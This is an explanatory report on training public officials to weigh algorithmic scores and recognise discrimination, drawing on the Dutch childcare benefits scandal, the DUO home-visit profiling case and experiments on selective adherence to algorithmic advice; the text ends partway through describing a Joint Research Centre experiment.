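# Training public officials to use algorithmic outputs and recognise discrimination in AI-assisted decisions

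## Algorithmic outputs, official decisions and discrimination: the basic terms

Public authorities in many countries use software to help officials decide who gets a benefit, which reports about children need a visit, where police patrol and what support a job seeker receives. The software produces an algorithmic output, meaning a score, flag, ranking, recommendation or machine-written text about a person or case, and an official makes the decision. Legislators and regulators often treat that official as a safeguard and expect training to make it effective. The training is meant to help officials resist wrong advice and recognise when a decision treats a group of people unfairly. These two aims are easy to confuse because a discriminatory output looks like any other mistake.

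### One claim, five outputs

In an invented case, Leila Haddad, a cleaner with two part-time employers, applies for help with her rent. The benefits agency's software compares her declared income with tax records and runs a statistical model that developers built from past fraud investigations. One employer paid her two months' wages at once in March, so the tax record shows more income for that month than she declared. Her file contains a letter from the employer explaining this. The claim then goes to a caseworker.

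If the screen shows a fraud score of 78 out of 100, the caseworker learns that the claim resembles, on the features the developers chose, claims that investigators once marked as fraudulent. The score adds no new fact about Haddad. It also does not necessarily mean that the chance of fraud is 78 per cent, because that chance depends on other figures, such as how common fraud is among all claimants.

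A flag carries even less information than a score. Someone at the agency chose a cut-off, perhaps 70, and the system flags every claim above it. The caseworker cannot tell a 71 from a 99, and she may assume that a claim without a flag is sound. A ranking might put Haddad twelfth among the day's 400 claims, which helps the caseworker choose which file to open first. But a ranking only compares claims with each other, so someone would be twelfth even on a day with no fraudulent claims.

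A recommendation, such as "suspend payment and request bank statements", goes beyond an estimate and proposes an action. It depends on a policy judgement about how bad it is to pay a fraudster compared with leaving an honest tenant short of rent, and the caseworker may never learn that anyone made that judgement. A machine-written summary is the hardest of the five outputs to treat with suspicion, because it reads like a colleague's note. The sentence "Claimant did not declare all income for March" is fluent but only half true. If the summary omits the employer's letter, a caseworker who reads it instead of the file will miss the one document that settles the matter.

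Agencies can show a confidence figure or a list of reasons beside the output. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, recommends both in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). But giving a reason can also make a bad output more persuasive. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, and their accuracy fell significantly when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a limited, easily readable explanation.

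### When support becomes the decision

Decision support is the use of an algorithmic output as one input to a decision that an official makes and answers for. Whether a use qualifies depends on how the official reaches the decision, not on what the procedure manual calls it. A practical test is whether the official had the time, information and authority to decide otherwise, and can give reasons beyond the output.

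"The score was high" fails the second part, while "The tax record shows double pay in March, the employer's letter accounts for it, and April is back to normal" passes. Even a conscientious caseworker may not be able to meet the first part, because she may have only ninety seconds per file, or need a manager's signature to depart from a recommendation but not to follow it.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, applies much the same test. Its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out criteria for "meaningful human involvement". Reviewers must be able to influence the outcome and have authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data behind the decision. They must do this in every case, before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are insufficient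 because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. The ICO's 2019 guidance also asked reviewers to take "additional factors" into account, which corresponds to the demand for reasons beyond the output.

A high rate of agreement with the software shows little by itself about whether an official is assessing the outputs. A caseworker who agrees 98 times in 100 may have an excellent tool, or she may be approving its outputs without checking them. Her recorded reasons show which is happening. *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), published by the law blog Data Protection Report, relayed the regulator's view that decisions may count as solely automated where reviewers routinely agree with the outputs and cannot demonstrate genuine assessment. Under the same guidance, reviewers should feel confident that nobody will penalise them for an override, which is a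 decision that departs from the output's recommendation.

Decision support can easily become automated decision-making. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that, in recruitment, most employers believed they were using candidate scores as decision support, while the evidence pointed to solely automated decisions. In its case study, a manager sees candidates rated red, amber or green, together with their written answers. She has been trained to review all of them, but she reads the green candidates' answers and only glances at the red candidates' before rejecting them, so the red candidates don't get the human decision that the green ones do. A benefits office could easily repeat this pattern by reading unflagged claims carefully and quickly suspending flagged ones, even though flagged claims most need human review.

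Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS sensibly concludes from such cases that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is making the decisions and supervise it accordingly.

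Courts have also ruled on this boundary. A note on *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* reports that in 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. In September 2025, an Austrian court reached the opposite conclusion about a tool that estimated job seekers' prospects. Eurofound's *Austrian court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) algorithm complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that advisers at the public employment service had retained full decision-making authority. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* adds that the software could not overwrite an adviser's change and that offices watched for advisers who accepted results routinely. These arrangements are worth copying. The tool will not return because the service had to delete its data in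 2020, as The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* notes.

### Following too much, too little or unevenly

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Haddad's caseworker makes the first error if she suspends payment with the employer's letter in front of her. She makes the second when the next claimant sends a forged tenancy agreement and she never opens the attachment because no flag appears.

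Algorithm aversion, the opposite of over-reliance, means discounting automated advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. For example, after a week of false alarms, a caseworker approves a claim without further checks, although the software has correctly matched its bank account to forty others. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or a prior belief about the person concerned. For example, the caseworker accepts a score of 78 for a claimant called Haddad, whom she takes for an immigrant. She telephones another claimant, Berg, to hear his side, although he has the same score and the same sort of discrepancy.

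Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, gets most of the attention, but people also often ignore such advice. The EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Accuracy dropped significantly when a suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a laboratory study whose participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing the algorithm's. It also cites a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, though in some of those cases they must simply have agreed with the tool. Thea Snow interviewed front-line officials for *From satisficing to artificing* and found that most combined the tool with their own judgement. Aversion to the tool was the next most common response,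 and deference was rare. Interviews probably undercount deference, since few officials will say that they simply approve what a tool recommends. Even so, trainers will often be wrong if they assume that every official trusts the tool.

Training that corrects one failing can worsen another. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses two quantities from signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception. Sensitivity is how well a person tells faulty outputs from sound ones. Response bias is how readily they report a fault, given the same evidence. A course made up of scandals may well make officials readier to report faults without making them better at recognising them. They would then reject more sound outputs as well as more faulty ones.

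How much harm is done by encouraging officials to override a tool depends on the tool's accuracy. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview for general readers, gives the hypothetical example of a diagnostic system that is right in 90 per cent of cases and doctors who are right in 80. If a newly sceptical doctor overrode 20 of every 100 outputs at random, she would on average reject 18 correct diagnoses to catch two wrong ones. Encouraging overrides also creates more opportunities for selective adherence, since officials who override more often have more chances to do so for people they find sympathetic. Restricting overrides in response brings back the problem of automation bias.

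### Direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and proxies

Selective adherence involves unequal treatment, which the law describes in its own terms. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, sex or disability. A clear example is a job-centre model that deducts points from women, so that a woman is placed in a lower support group than a man with the same work history.

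Indirect discrimination arises when an authority applies a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Suppose the benefits agency closes the claim of anyone who misses a telephone check. Deaf claimants will lose money more often than others. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) explains in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, that indirect discrimination does not require intent. Under EU law the authority must show a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim. Whether the agency needs to check by telephone alone, when a text message might do, is debatable, and nobody can settle it by looking at one file.

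A proxy is a permitted data item that carries information about a protected characteristic. The agency may delete ethnicity from Haddad's record but keep her postcode. If most residents of that postcode share an immigrant background, the model can still score them higher as a group. Other proxies are less obvious. Zuiderveen Borgesius cites researchers who predicted Facebook users' sexual orientation from their lists of friends. Deleting every possible proxy is rarely a workable solution, because many are also relevant to the decision. Using a proxy often amounts to indirect discrimination. A manager who chooses one in order to target a group discriminates intentionally, which outsiders will have trouble detecting.

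### How bias enters

Past records are the best-known source of discrimination in algorithmic outputs. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applicants and modelled it on earlier admissions. The earlier selectors had apparently favoured men and applicants without an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their preferences. Records can mislead even when every entry is true. If police stop one ethnic group more often, that group appears more often in the crime data. A model built on the data then sends more officers to the same streets, where they record more crime. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) gives a similar example in *Artificial intelligence in public services* (2022), in which a police force arrests young people and Black people more than others, releases most of them without charge, and trains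 its facial recognition on the images it kept.

The choice of what to predict is a second route to discrimination. Developers need something they can count, which may be a poor stand-in for what the agency cares about. In Zuiderveen Borgesius's example, an employer who defines a good worker as one who is rarely late marks down people who live far from the city centre, who may disproportionately have immigrant backgrounds. A benefits agency might want to predict fraud but settle for predicting overpayment, because its accounts record overpayments. Honest people who have irregular wages or struggle with the language on the form get overpaid too. Haddad would score high on such a model without anyone having built prejudice into it.

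Bias can also enter through the way people use the software's output. *Man and machine* reports a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which algorithmic advice lowered false positives, meaning people flagged although the suspected fact is untrue, for both Black and white defendants, but had a disparate racial impact for high-risk defendants. People can also reduce bias. *Better Together?* (2025) found in a child-protection field trial that workers supported by an algorithm produced smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and socio-economic status than the algorithm would have produced alone. An official may therefore add bias or remove it, and an audit of the software alone cannot show which.

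### Two aims of training

Resisting wrong advice means comparing an output with the facts of a case. Recognising discrimination means comparing the treatment of one person or group with that of another, and the evidence for this is usually outside the case file. Haddad's caseworker can find the employer's letter in the file, but nothing there shows that the software flags tenants from Haddad's postcode twice as often as tenants with similar finances across the river. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube et al., 2026) treats detectable cues as a precondition for any monitoring. An official needs figures across many cases to detect group patterns.

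An official also needs a standard for judging whether an output is wrong or unfair. Accuracy has one in principle, since a claim either was fraudulent or was not. For unfairness, Langer and colleagues point out, somebody first has to choose the standard, and reasonable people choose differently. The long dispute over COMPAS, a reoffending score used in American courts, was largely about whether fairness requires equal error rates across racial groups or requires a given score to indicate the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Where underlying reoffending rates differ, a system generally cannot meet both standards. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that an overseer protecting job candidates' rights would have to look to non-discrimination law, whatever statistical measure of fairness the supplier had adopted.

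Accurate advice can therefore be discriminatory, and an official who has learned only to spot errors may accept it. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) built two versions of a system for choosing job and loan applicants. The version that used gender and nationality was more accurate, at about 91 per cent against 85, though the researchers had no separate data on which to test either. The personnel and banking professionals who used the systems often chose against the advice, but they followed the discriminatory version as readily as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

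## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: what officials did with a risk score

Unlike the professionals in that experiment, the officials who checked childcare benefit claims at the Dutch tax authority had no warning that the system's advice might discriminate. From 2013 a risk model selected claims for them to review, and for years it raised the risk scores of parents who were not Dutch citizens. The officials knew that the model had selected a claim, but they did not know why.

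The model was one part of a larger failure. For about a decade the tax authority's benefits office reclaimed whole years of benefit from parents who had made small mistakes or none, and it treated many of them as fraudsters. Families fell into debt and some lost their homes. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report on compensation, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

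### One application, from score to repayment demand

The most detailed account of the software is *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen: De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020 by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). About 583,000 households received childcare benefit at the time. The benefits office pays it in advance and calculates the exact entitlement afterwards.

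Suppose Ama Boateng, an invented applicant with a Ghanaian passport and a low income, spends €12,000 a year on day care. The state covers up to 96 per cent of the cost for low-income parents, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). At that rate, she receives €11,520 and pays the remaining €480.

The office's software calculated a draft award, and the risk model then scored the application between 0 and 1. Developers had trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications and kept adding new ones. The more an application resembled the incorrect examples, the higher it scored. The model compared applications on several dozen indicators, including the distance between the home and the day-care centre and whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The office's director told investigators that being a foreigner raised the score but could not make it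 high without other indicators.

Applications with low scores went through automatically. One employee told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications each month. The office gave a slightly different account, saying that staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring ones below that.

The official who opened Boateng's file could see her nationality, because a foreign parent's entitlement depends on lawful residence, but not which indicators had produced her risk score. He therefore could not know that her nationality had already raised her score. He might check her data without contacting her, telephone her, ask for documents or invite her to the counter. Her payments could stop in the meantime. If he was satisfied, the office released the money with any arrears. Otherwise, he could label her a fraudster.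 Amnesty International found that parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer.

Suppose he then discovers that Boateng paid only €400 of her €480 contribution. Under the office's "all-or-nothing" practice, she would lose her entitlement for the entire year because of the €80 shortfall. She would have to repay €11,520, which she had already spent on day care.

The repayment terms then depended on whether the office attributed the debt to "intent or gross negligence". If it did not, Boateng could ask for instalments she could afford, and the office would stop active collection after two years. If it did, she had to repay everything in 24 monthly instalments of €480, each as much as her own contribution for the whole year. If she fell behind, the office could seize her car or force the sale of her home.

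*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), by the parliamentary committee Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, reports that the office applied this label to between 25,000 and 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019. The government later examined a sample and judged 94 per cent of the labels in it unjustified by the standards of 2020, in some cases because nobody had properly recorded a reason. A memo from February 2016 proposed giving the label, without any check, to every parent who owed more than €3,000, so that staff could clear 7,000 requests for payment plans quickly. Amnesty International says the office actually did this.

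### The risk model

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the nationality indicator was unlawful and discriminatory, because the office did not need it and had no objective justification for treating foreigners differently in this way. Lawful residence does matter for entitlement, but the model had no indicator for that, and the nationality indicator only separated Dutch citizens from everyone else.

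The tax authority stopped using the indicator in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict incorrect applications. The authority might have kept it if it had still predicted well. By the authority's account, the indicator had been in use since 2013, although the surviving records begin in March 2016.

Training could have helped Boateng's reviewer to treat her selection as a reason to look at the file rather than as evidence against her, which is useful especially when an official has to judge whether a mistake was innocent. But no course could have taught him to detect that the model used nationality as an indicator, because he saw neither the list of indicators nor the applications that the model had not flagged.

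The people who maintained the model were much better placed to recognise the discrimination, because their scorecards listed each indicator and its points, and nationality was one of the indicators. Anyone with basic training in discrimination law should have questioned its use. For this model, the people to train were therefore developers, lawyers and managers, while reviewers needed the list of indicators, along with figures on whom the model selected.

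### Officials' own investigations

Officials also used nationality in searches they designed themselves. In January 2014 the benefits office learned that colleagues had found false deductions for charitable gifts in the tax returns of 120 to 150 people. The returns came from one internet address, which the colleagues linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. In response, the office retrieved the records of every Ghanaian citizen who had recently applied for a benefit, including 6,047 who had applied for childcare benefit. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not establish why a report about at most 150 people had led to a search of thousands. The colleague who passed on the report had suspected that somebody was exploiting Ghanaians, not that Ghanaians were committing the fraud. The office later found in its own analysis that a shared neighbourhood was a more likely explanation than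 a shared nationality.

From 2013 staff also routinely asked for lists of applicants' nationalities when they followed up reports of organised fraud. These lists included the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, which the model never used. Staff sometimes added the model's risk scores to the same files. A foreign parent's high score could then look like independent support for a suspicion, although nationality had contributed to the score. Amnesty International also cites officials who called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest".

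A special anti-fraud team, set up in 2013, investigated childcare agencies and the parents who used them. The office then stopped payments to whole groups of parents before examining any of them individually. Senior officials spoke of an "80/20" approach, which assumed that 80 per cent of the parents were at fault. The parliamentary committee found no figures to support this assumption. The office used the approach even in a case where investigators had concluded that the agency was not committing fraud. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised its treatment of 232 families in that case.

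Front-line training would probably have helped most in the Ghanaian search, where the officials knew what they were searching for and how many people the original report concerned. A course could have taught them to ask what connected each person to the suspicion apart from a passport. It could also have taught them that a second nationality has no bearing on a Dutch citizen's claim. But I doubt it would have ended the group investigations, because the tax authority's leadership had accepted them.

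It is hard to tell how much individual caseworkers believed in this approach, because Parliament had excluded the role of junior officials from the committee's remit. However, the anti-fraud team's weekly reports suggest that its staff thought it unlikely that parents were acting in good faith.

### Harsh law and all-or-nothing recovery

The benefits law of 2005 had no hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The Council of State, which advises on legislation and is the highest administrative court, had recommended one. The cabinet refused because the office had to process huge numbers of payments mechanically. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired a later parliamentary inquiry, also criticised lawmakers for leaving the meaning of a crucial article unclear.

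The law did not clearly require all-or-nothing recovery. In 2009 the office asked the state's lawyer whether it could cancel the whole benefit when a parent had paid no contribution. He advised it to assess each case individually and thought proportionate awards were possible, though he said the strict reading could also be defended. The office chose the strict reading and later extended it to administrative errors such as a missing signature. The Council of State upheld this practice until October 2019, and the government introduced proportionate awards that December.

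By then a caseworker had very little discretion and could not have replaced the office's policy with his own. Training might have helped him see that €11,520 was absurdly disproportionate to an €80 shortfall, but most people would see that without a course. He could still have reported the problem, checked more carefully whether Boateng had really underpaid, or told her exactly which document to send.

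Some officials objected. In August 2013 civil servants at the social affairs ministry told their minister that full recovery was a severe penalty for parents who had not known the rules. In late 2014 tax officials proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution. The social affairs ministry opposed the change, and full recovery continued for five more years. These officials recognised the injustice without special training but lacked the power to end it.

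### Management pressure

In 2013 the Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had collected rent and health benefits using false addresses. The state secretary for finance and two senior managers then told the benefits staff in person that they wanted a tougher approach to fraud. The benefits office received €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it earned back the same amount every year by cutting unjustified benefit payments. Managers worked to this target until 2019. Amnesty International argues that the target gave the office a reason to take as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct.

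A caseworker who spent an extra hour clearing up Boateng's payment records would not have helped meet the savings target. Training him to be careful while his managers counted savings would have given him conflicting instructions, and his managers made the decisions about his workload and career. A better remedy would have been to count wrongful recoveries as losses.

In March 2017 the office's technical coordinator wrote a memo that listed mistakes in the case of the 232 families and argued for redress, but nobody told the state secretary. That September he informed parliament that there was no sign of unnecessary harm, an answer he later called idiotic. In July 2017 the tax authority had also told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. It did not correct this statement until April 2019.

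The regulator fined the minister of finance, who was legally responsible for the data, rather than individual officials. The first fine, in 2021, was €2.75 million for the use of nationality data, according to the Dutch technology site Computable. The second, in 2022, was €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The main conclusion of the later inquiry, in the House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*, was that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens.

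### Compensation in 2025 and 2026

In January 2021 the cabinet promised each victim at least €30,000. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied, and the government had assessed almost all of them. The 43,753 it recognised as victims had received about €40,400 each on average, or more than €1.7 billion in total, according to figures the Dutch senate published (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

Full assessments found that about 14,740 parents were victims after a quick first check had not established this. At the second stage, the assessors had more time and information, and they listened to each parent's account. Boateng's original reviewer would have needed the same things to review the case carefully.

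Many parents are still waiting for the rest of their money. By 1 June 2026, more than 20,000 had claimed compensation for additional damage, and the government expected a total of about 26,000 claims, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament dated 3 July. The government aims to finish paying by the end of 2027. In a ruling on the delays on 3 June, the Council of State found that financial penalties no longer pushed the authorities to decide on time.

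The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The state secretary rejected this, arguing that the reporting relied on records of letters sent to parents and that those records do not show whether or how a parent replied. She also refused to reassess everyone, so the exact number of people the office wronged will probably remain in dispute.

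### Home visits to students

A much simpler system can also discriminate, as happened at DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency. DUO gave larger grants to students who lived away from their parents, and sent inspectors to check whether they lived at the address they had given. From 2012 to 2023 it used a risk profile to help choose whom to visit. The profile was not self-learning and did not include nationality or ethnicity. It gave more points to younger students, those in vocational education and those who lived close to their parents. Staff then chose students for home visits from among the high scorers.

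Students with a migration background more often attended vocational courses and lived near their parents, so these criteria acted as proxies for migration background and the profile selected those students more often. Each criterion might seem sensible to an official. For example, a student who claims to live two streets from her parents may well be sleeping at home. The official could not see the effect on the group because DUO did not record students' migration background. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit organisation, needed aggregate figures from the national statistics office to measure the effect.

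The government apologised in March 2024. That November it set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 current and former students, and the data protection authority concluded that DUO's method had been discriminatory and unlawful. Training could have prompted DUO's staff to question the three criteria and ask for a random comparison group, but it could not have replaced the missing statistics.

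### What Dutch authorities introduced for staff

Dutch authorities have since produced several tools to prevent a repeat. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights published a framework for judging whether a risk profile discriminates, and the government published a human rights impact assessment for algorithms, a list of questions that a project team answers together before and during a system's use. Both are meant for the people who could have removed the nationality indicator.

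The State Commission against Discrimination and Racism, which the government set up in 2022, developed a discrimination test for public services. Organisations use it to examine their rules, working methods and contact with the public, as well as their software. A test of the risk model alone would have missed the search of 6,047 Ghanaians.

In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority issued guidance on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions. Its criteria for reviewing officials resemble the British regulator's, and it makes the organisation responsible for giving officials the means to meet them. Under such a standard, the benefits office could hardly have defended a review in which the official did not know why he had been given the file.

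Central government's training for civil servants has included a programme of ethics discussions. Few civil servants could have missed the lesson of the scandal itself, which makes it harder to interpret a later survey experiment on how they respond to algorithmic advice. In the compensation operation, staff who handle parents' objections have attended workshops, and two coaches train them at work in how to talk with parents and find a suitable solution. The Ministerie van Financiën has also clarified what these staff and their managers may decide for themselves, in rules that apply from early 2026.

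## Two experiments on whether people correct discriminatory advice

Dutch civil servants completed that survey experiment in February 2021, weeks after the cabinet had resigned over the benefits scandal. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) also reports two earlier studies in which ordinary citizens did almost the same task. Comparing the civil servants with the citizens gives an imperfect view of officials who had just learned a lot about discriminatory software without taking a course. Gaudeul and colleagues tried a direct warning on personnel and banking professionals in an experiment that they ran for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service.

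### Which teacher to dismiss

In the Dutch studies, each participant acted as a board member of a fictional secondary school. The school had hired three science teachers for a trial year and could keep only two, so the participant had to choose whose contract to end. A table showed a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher, which was positive, mixed or negative, and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well the teacher would perform. Half the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

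The scores always conflicted with the written evaluations. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the negative evaluation, and in one version of the task she had the best of the three. A participant who dismissed her was following the score against the written evidence. The researchers were thinking of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over a low algorithmic score despite a good record. They chose a school because Dutch school boards include parents and other lay members, so an ordinary citizen could face such a decision.

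Few participants followed the score. In the first study, with 605 people in February 2020, 11.5 per cent followed it when it came from the algorithm and 11.9 per cent when it came from the consultants. In the second study, with 904 people a month later, the figures were 10.8 and 9.5 per cent. Across both studies, 11.1 per cent followed the algorithm and 10.5 per cent the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About four in five dismissed the teacher with the negative evaluation instead.

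The comparison with consultants is the best feature of this design. Earlier experiments with risk scores in criminal justice compared people who received an algorithm's advice with people who received none, so they could not separate trust in machines from trust in any expert who supplies a number. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no sign that participants trusted the algorithm more than the consultants. Their combined sample was large enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points but could have missed a smaller one.

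But the task made it unusually easy to resist the score. The contrary evidence was in the next column of the same table, whereas a caseworker may have to find it in a long file. Participants had no other cases waiting and no manager to answer to. They also had no experience of the tool, and the researchers warn that officials may defer more as they get used to such systems. Over-reliance is well documented in aviation and health care, where people have worked with mostly reliable automation for years.

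The task also had no correct answer. If the score was 95 per cent accurate, dismissing the teacher with a 4 may have been the better decision. The results show that people were willing to override a score, but not that they could tell a wrong score from a right one. A course meant to improve officials' judgement needs to test them on cases with known outcomes.

### A change of surname

The second study also tested for selective adherence based on ethnic stereotypes. For about half the participants, the researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. The others saw only typical Dutch surnames, such as Jansen and Verhagen. The researchers limited this analysis to the 792 participants of Dutch descent, among whom they expected negative stereotypes to be stronger.

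Of the 383 participants who saw the name El Amrani, 12.3 per cent (47 people) followed the score and dismissed her, compared with 8.6 per cent (35 people) of the 409 who saw a Dutch surname beside the same score. The finding therefore depends on about a dozen decisions.

The gap is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 5 in 100 on a one-sided test (p = 0.04), but not on a two-sided test (p = 0.083). If surnames had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large against El Amrani in about 4 of every 100 such studies, which is the one-sided result. The two-sided test also counts gaps in her favour, and chance would produce a gap at least this large in either direction in about 8 of every 100 studies.

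The researchers' use of a one-sided test was reasonable in that they had registered their prediction before collecting the data. However, a one-sided test makes sense only if a result in the opposite direction would count as no finding. When the third study produced an opposite result, they used a two-sided test and treated the result as meaningful. Under these rules, chance alone would produce a "significant" result in about 7.5 of every 100 studies. When they counted only participants who had read the task properly, the gap also shrank to 9.5 against 7 per cent and was no longer significant on either test. The second study is best read as suggestive evidence of selective adherence.

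The study is even weaker evidence about algorithms. Among participants who thought consultants had produced the score, 12.9 per cent followed it against El Amrani and 6.2 per cent against a teacher with a Dutch surname. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 per cent. Nearly all of the gap therefore came from participants who thought the advice was from human experts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence occurred with both kinds of advice, because the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance (p = 0.147). But a non-significant difference does not show that both gaps exist, and a one-point gap among 405 people is very weak evidence. The study does give good reason to doubt their other prediction, that an algorithm would make people more willing to act on a stereotype.

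No participant could have noticed this pattern, because each saw only one group of three teachers. Someone who dismissed El Amrani could sincerely have said that she had the lowest score and the tool was 95 per cent accurate. The unequal treatment appeared only when the researchers compared hundreds of decisions, so asking individual caseworkers to examine their own decisions would probably not reveal it.

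### Civil servants after the scandal

For the third study, a government-owned research programme invited 3,294 civil servants, and 1,345 took part. They worked for ministries, municipalities, provinces, water boards, the police and the defence organisation. They were older than Dutch civil servants in general, with an average age of 55, and only 28.5 per cent were women. In this version the lowest-scoring teacher always had the best written evaluation.

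These officials trusted the algorithm less than they trusted the consultants. 4.8 per cent followed the algorithm's score, compared with 8.6 per cent who followed the consultants' (p = 0.006). The effect of the surname also reversed. Among the 1,203 participants of Dutch descent, 5.0 per cent followed the score when it was against El Amrani, compared with 8.3 per cent when it was against a teacher with a Dutch surname (p = 0.020, this time two-sided). The following table shows how many participants in each group dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

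| Participants and source of the score | Dutch surname | El Amrani |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

The officials did not show selective adherence against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, but they did not treat the teachers equally either. Equal treatment would have produced similar percentages in both columns. They may have read the written evaluation more carefully when the low score belonged to El Amrani, which would have helped her, but a teacher called Jansen with the same excellent evaluation deserved the same care. Training that teaches officials to be careful only with groups they have read about in the news could produce the same imbalance.

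### Did awareness make the difference?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal explains the officials' behaviour. A parliamentary report on it had appeared in December 2020, and the experiment closely resembled it. When the researchers asked for examples of public bodies using algorithms, a third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal, and many criticised it without prompting. Earlier psychological research also suggests that people can restrain racial bias when they have a strong motive.

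This is plausible, but nobody had given the task to civil servants before the scandal, so the researchers could compare the officials only with citizens surveyed a year earlier. The civil servants were older and better educated than those citizens, and they had professional experience of applying rules to people. They might have treated El Amrani just as favourably in 2019. The researchers doubt this because other studies have found discrimination among professional officials, but those studies used different tasks in different places.

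The officials may also have given the answers they thought they should give. They knew the survey came from a panel with links to the government, and they answered it while newspapers were full of stories about discrimination by civil servants. Although the survey was anonymous, an official who guessed the purpose of the surname El Amrani had reason to be careful. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but consider genuine awareness more likely. Their data cannot show which explanation is right, because both would lead to the same answers.

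Among the 498 civil servants who said they had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent the consultants, which is not a significant difference. Wariness of the algorithm was therefore linked to knowing about such systems. This is consistent with the awareness explanation, but it does not show why officials treated El Amrani more favourably. They did so even when they believed that consultants had produced her score, so distrust of software cannot be the whole explanation. Officials who knew nothing about government algorithms also almost certainly knew that the cabinet had fallen over the treatment of migrant families.

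A fairer test would have reminded half the officials, chosen at random, of the scandal before they began. The third study gives some hope that awareness can change decisions, but it cannot show how long the change lasts or whether officials would apply the lesson to groups that had not been in the news, such as deaf claimants who miss a telephone check. A course could test both by repeating the exercise some months later with a different group of claimants.

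### A warning before the decision

Dutch officials had learned about software and discrimination in general from the benefits scandal, whereas the Joint Research Centre's researchers warned participants about the particular system they were about to use. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of this experiment.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. As job applicants, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. As loan applicants, they decided how much, if anything, they would pay back if a banker lent them 100 points and the money grew to 300. The researchers then trained software to predict who would add well and who would repay generously.

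The "fair" system used an applicant's age, education, income and interview score, which came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" system also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

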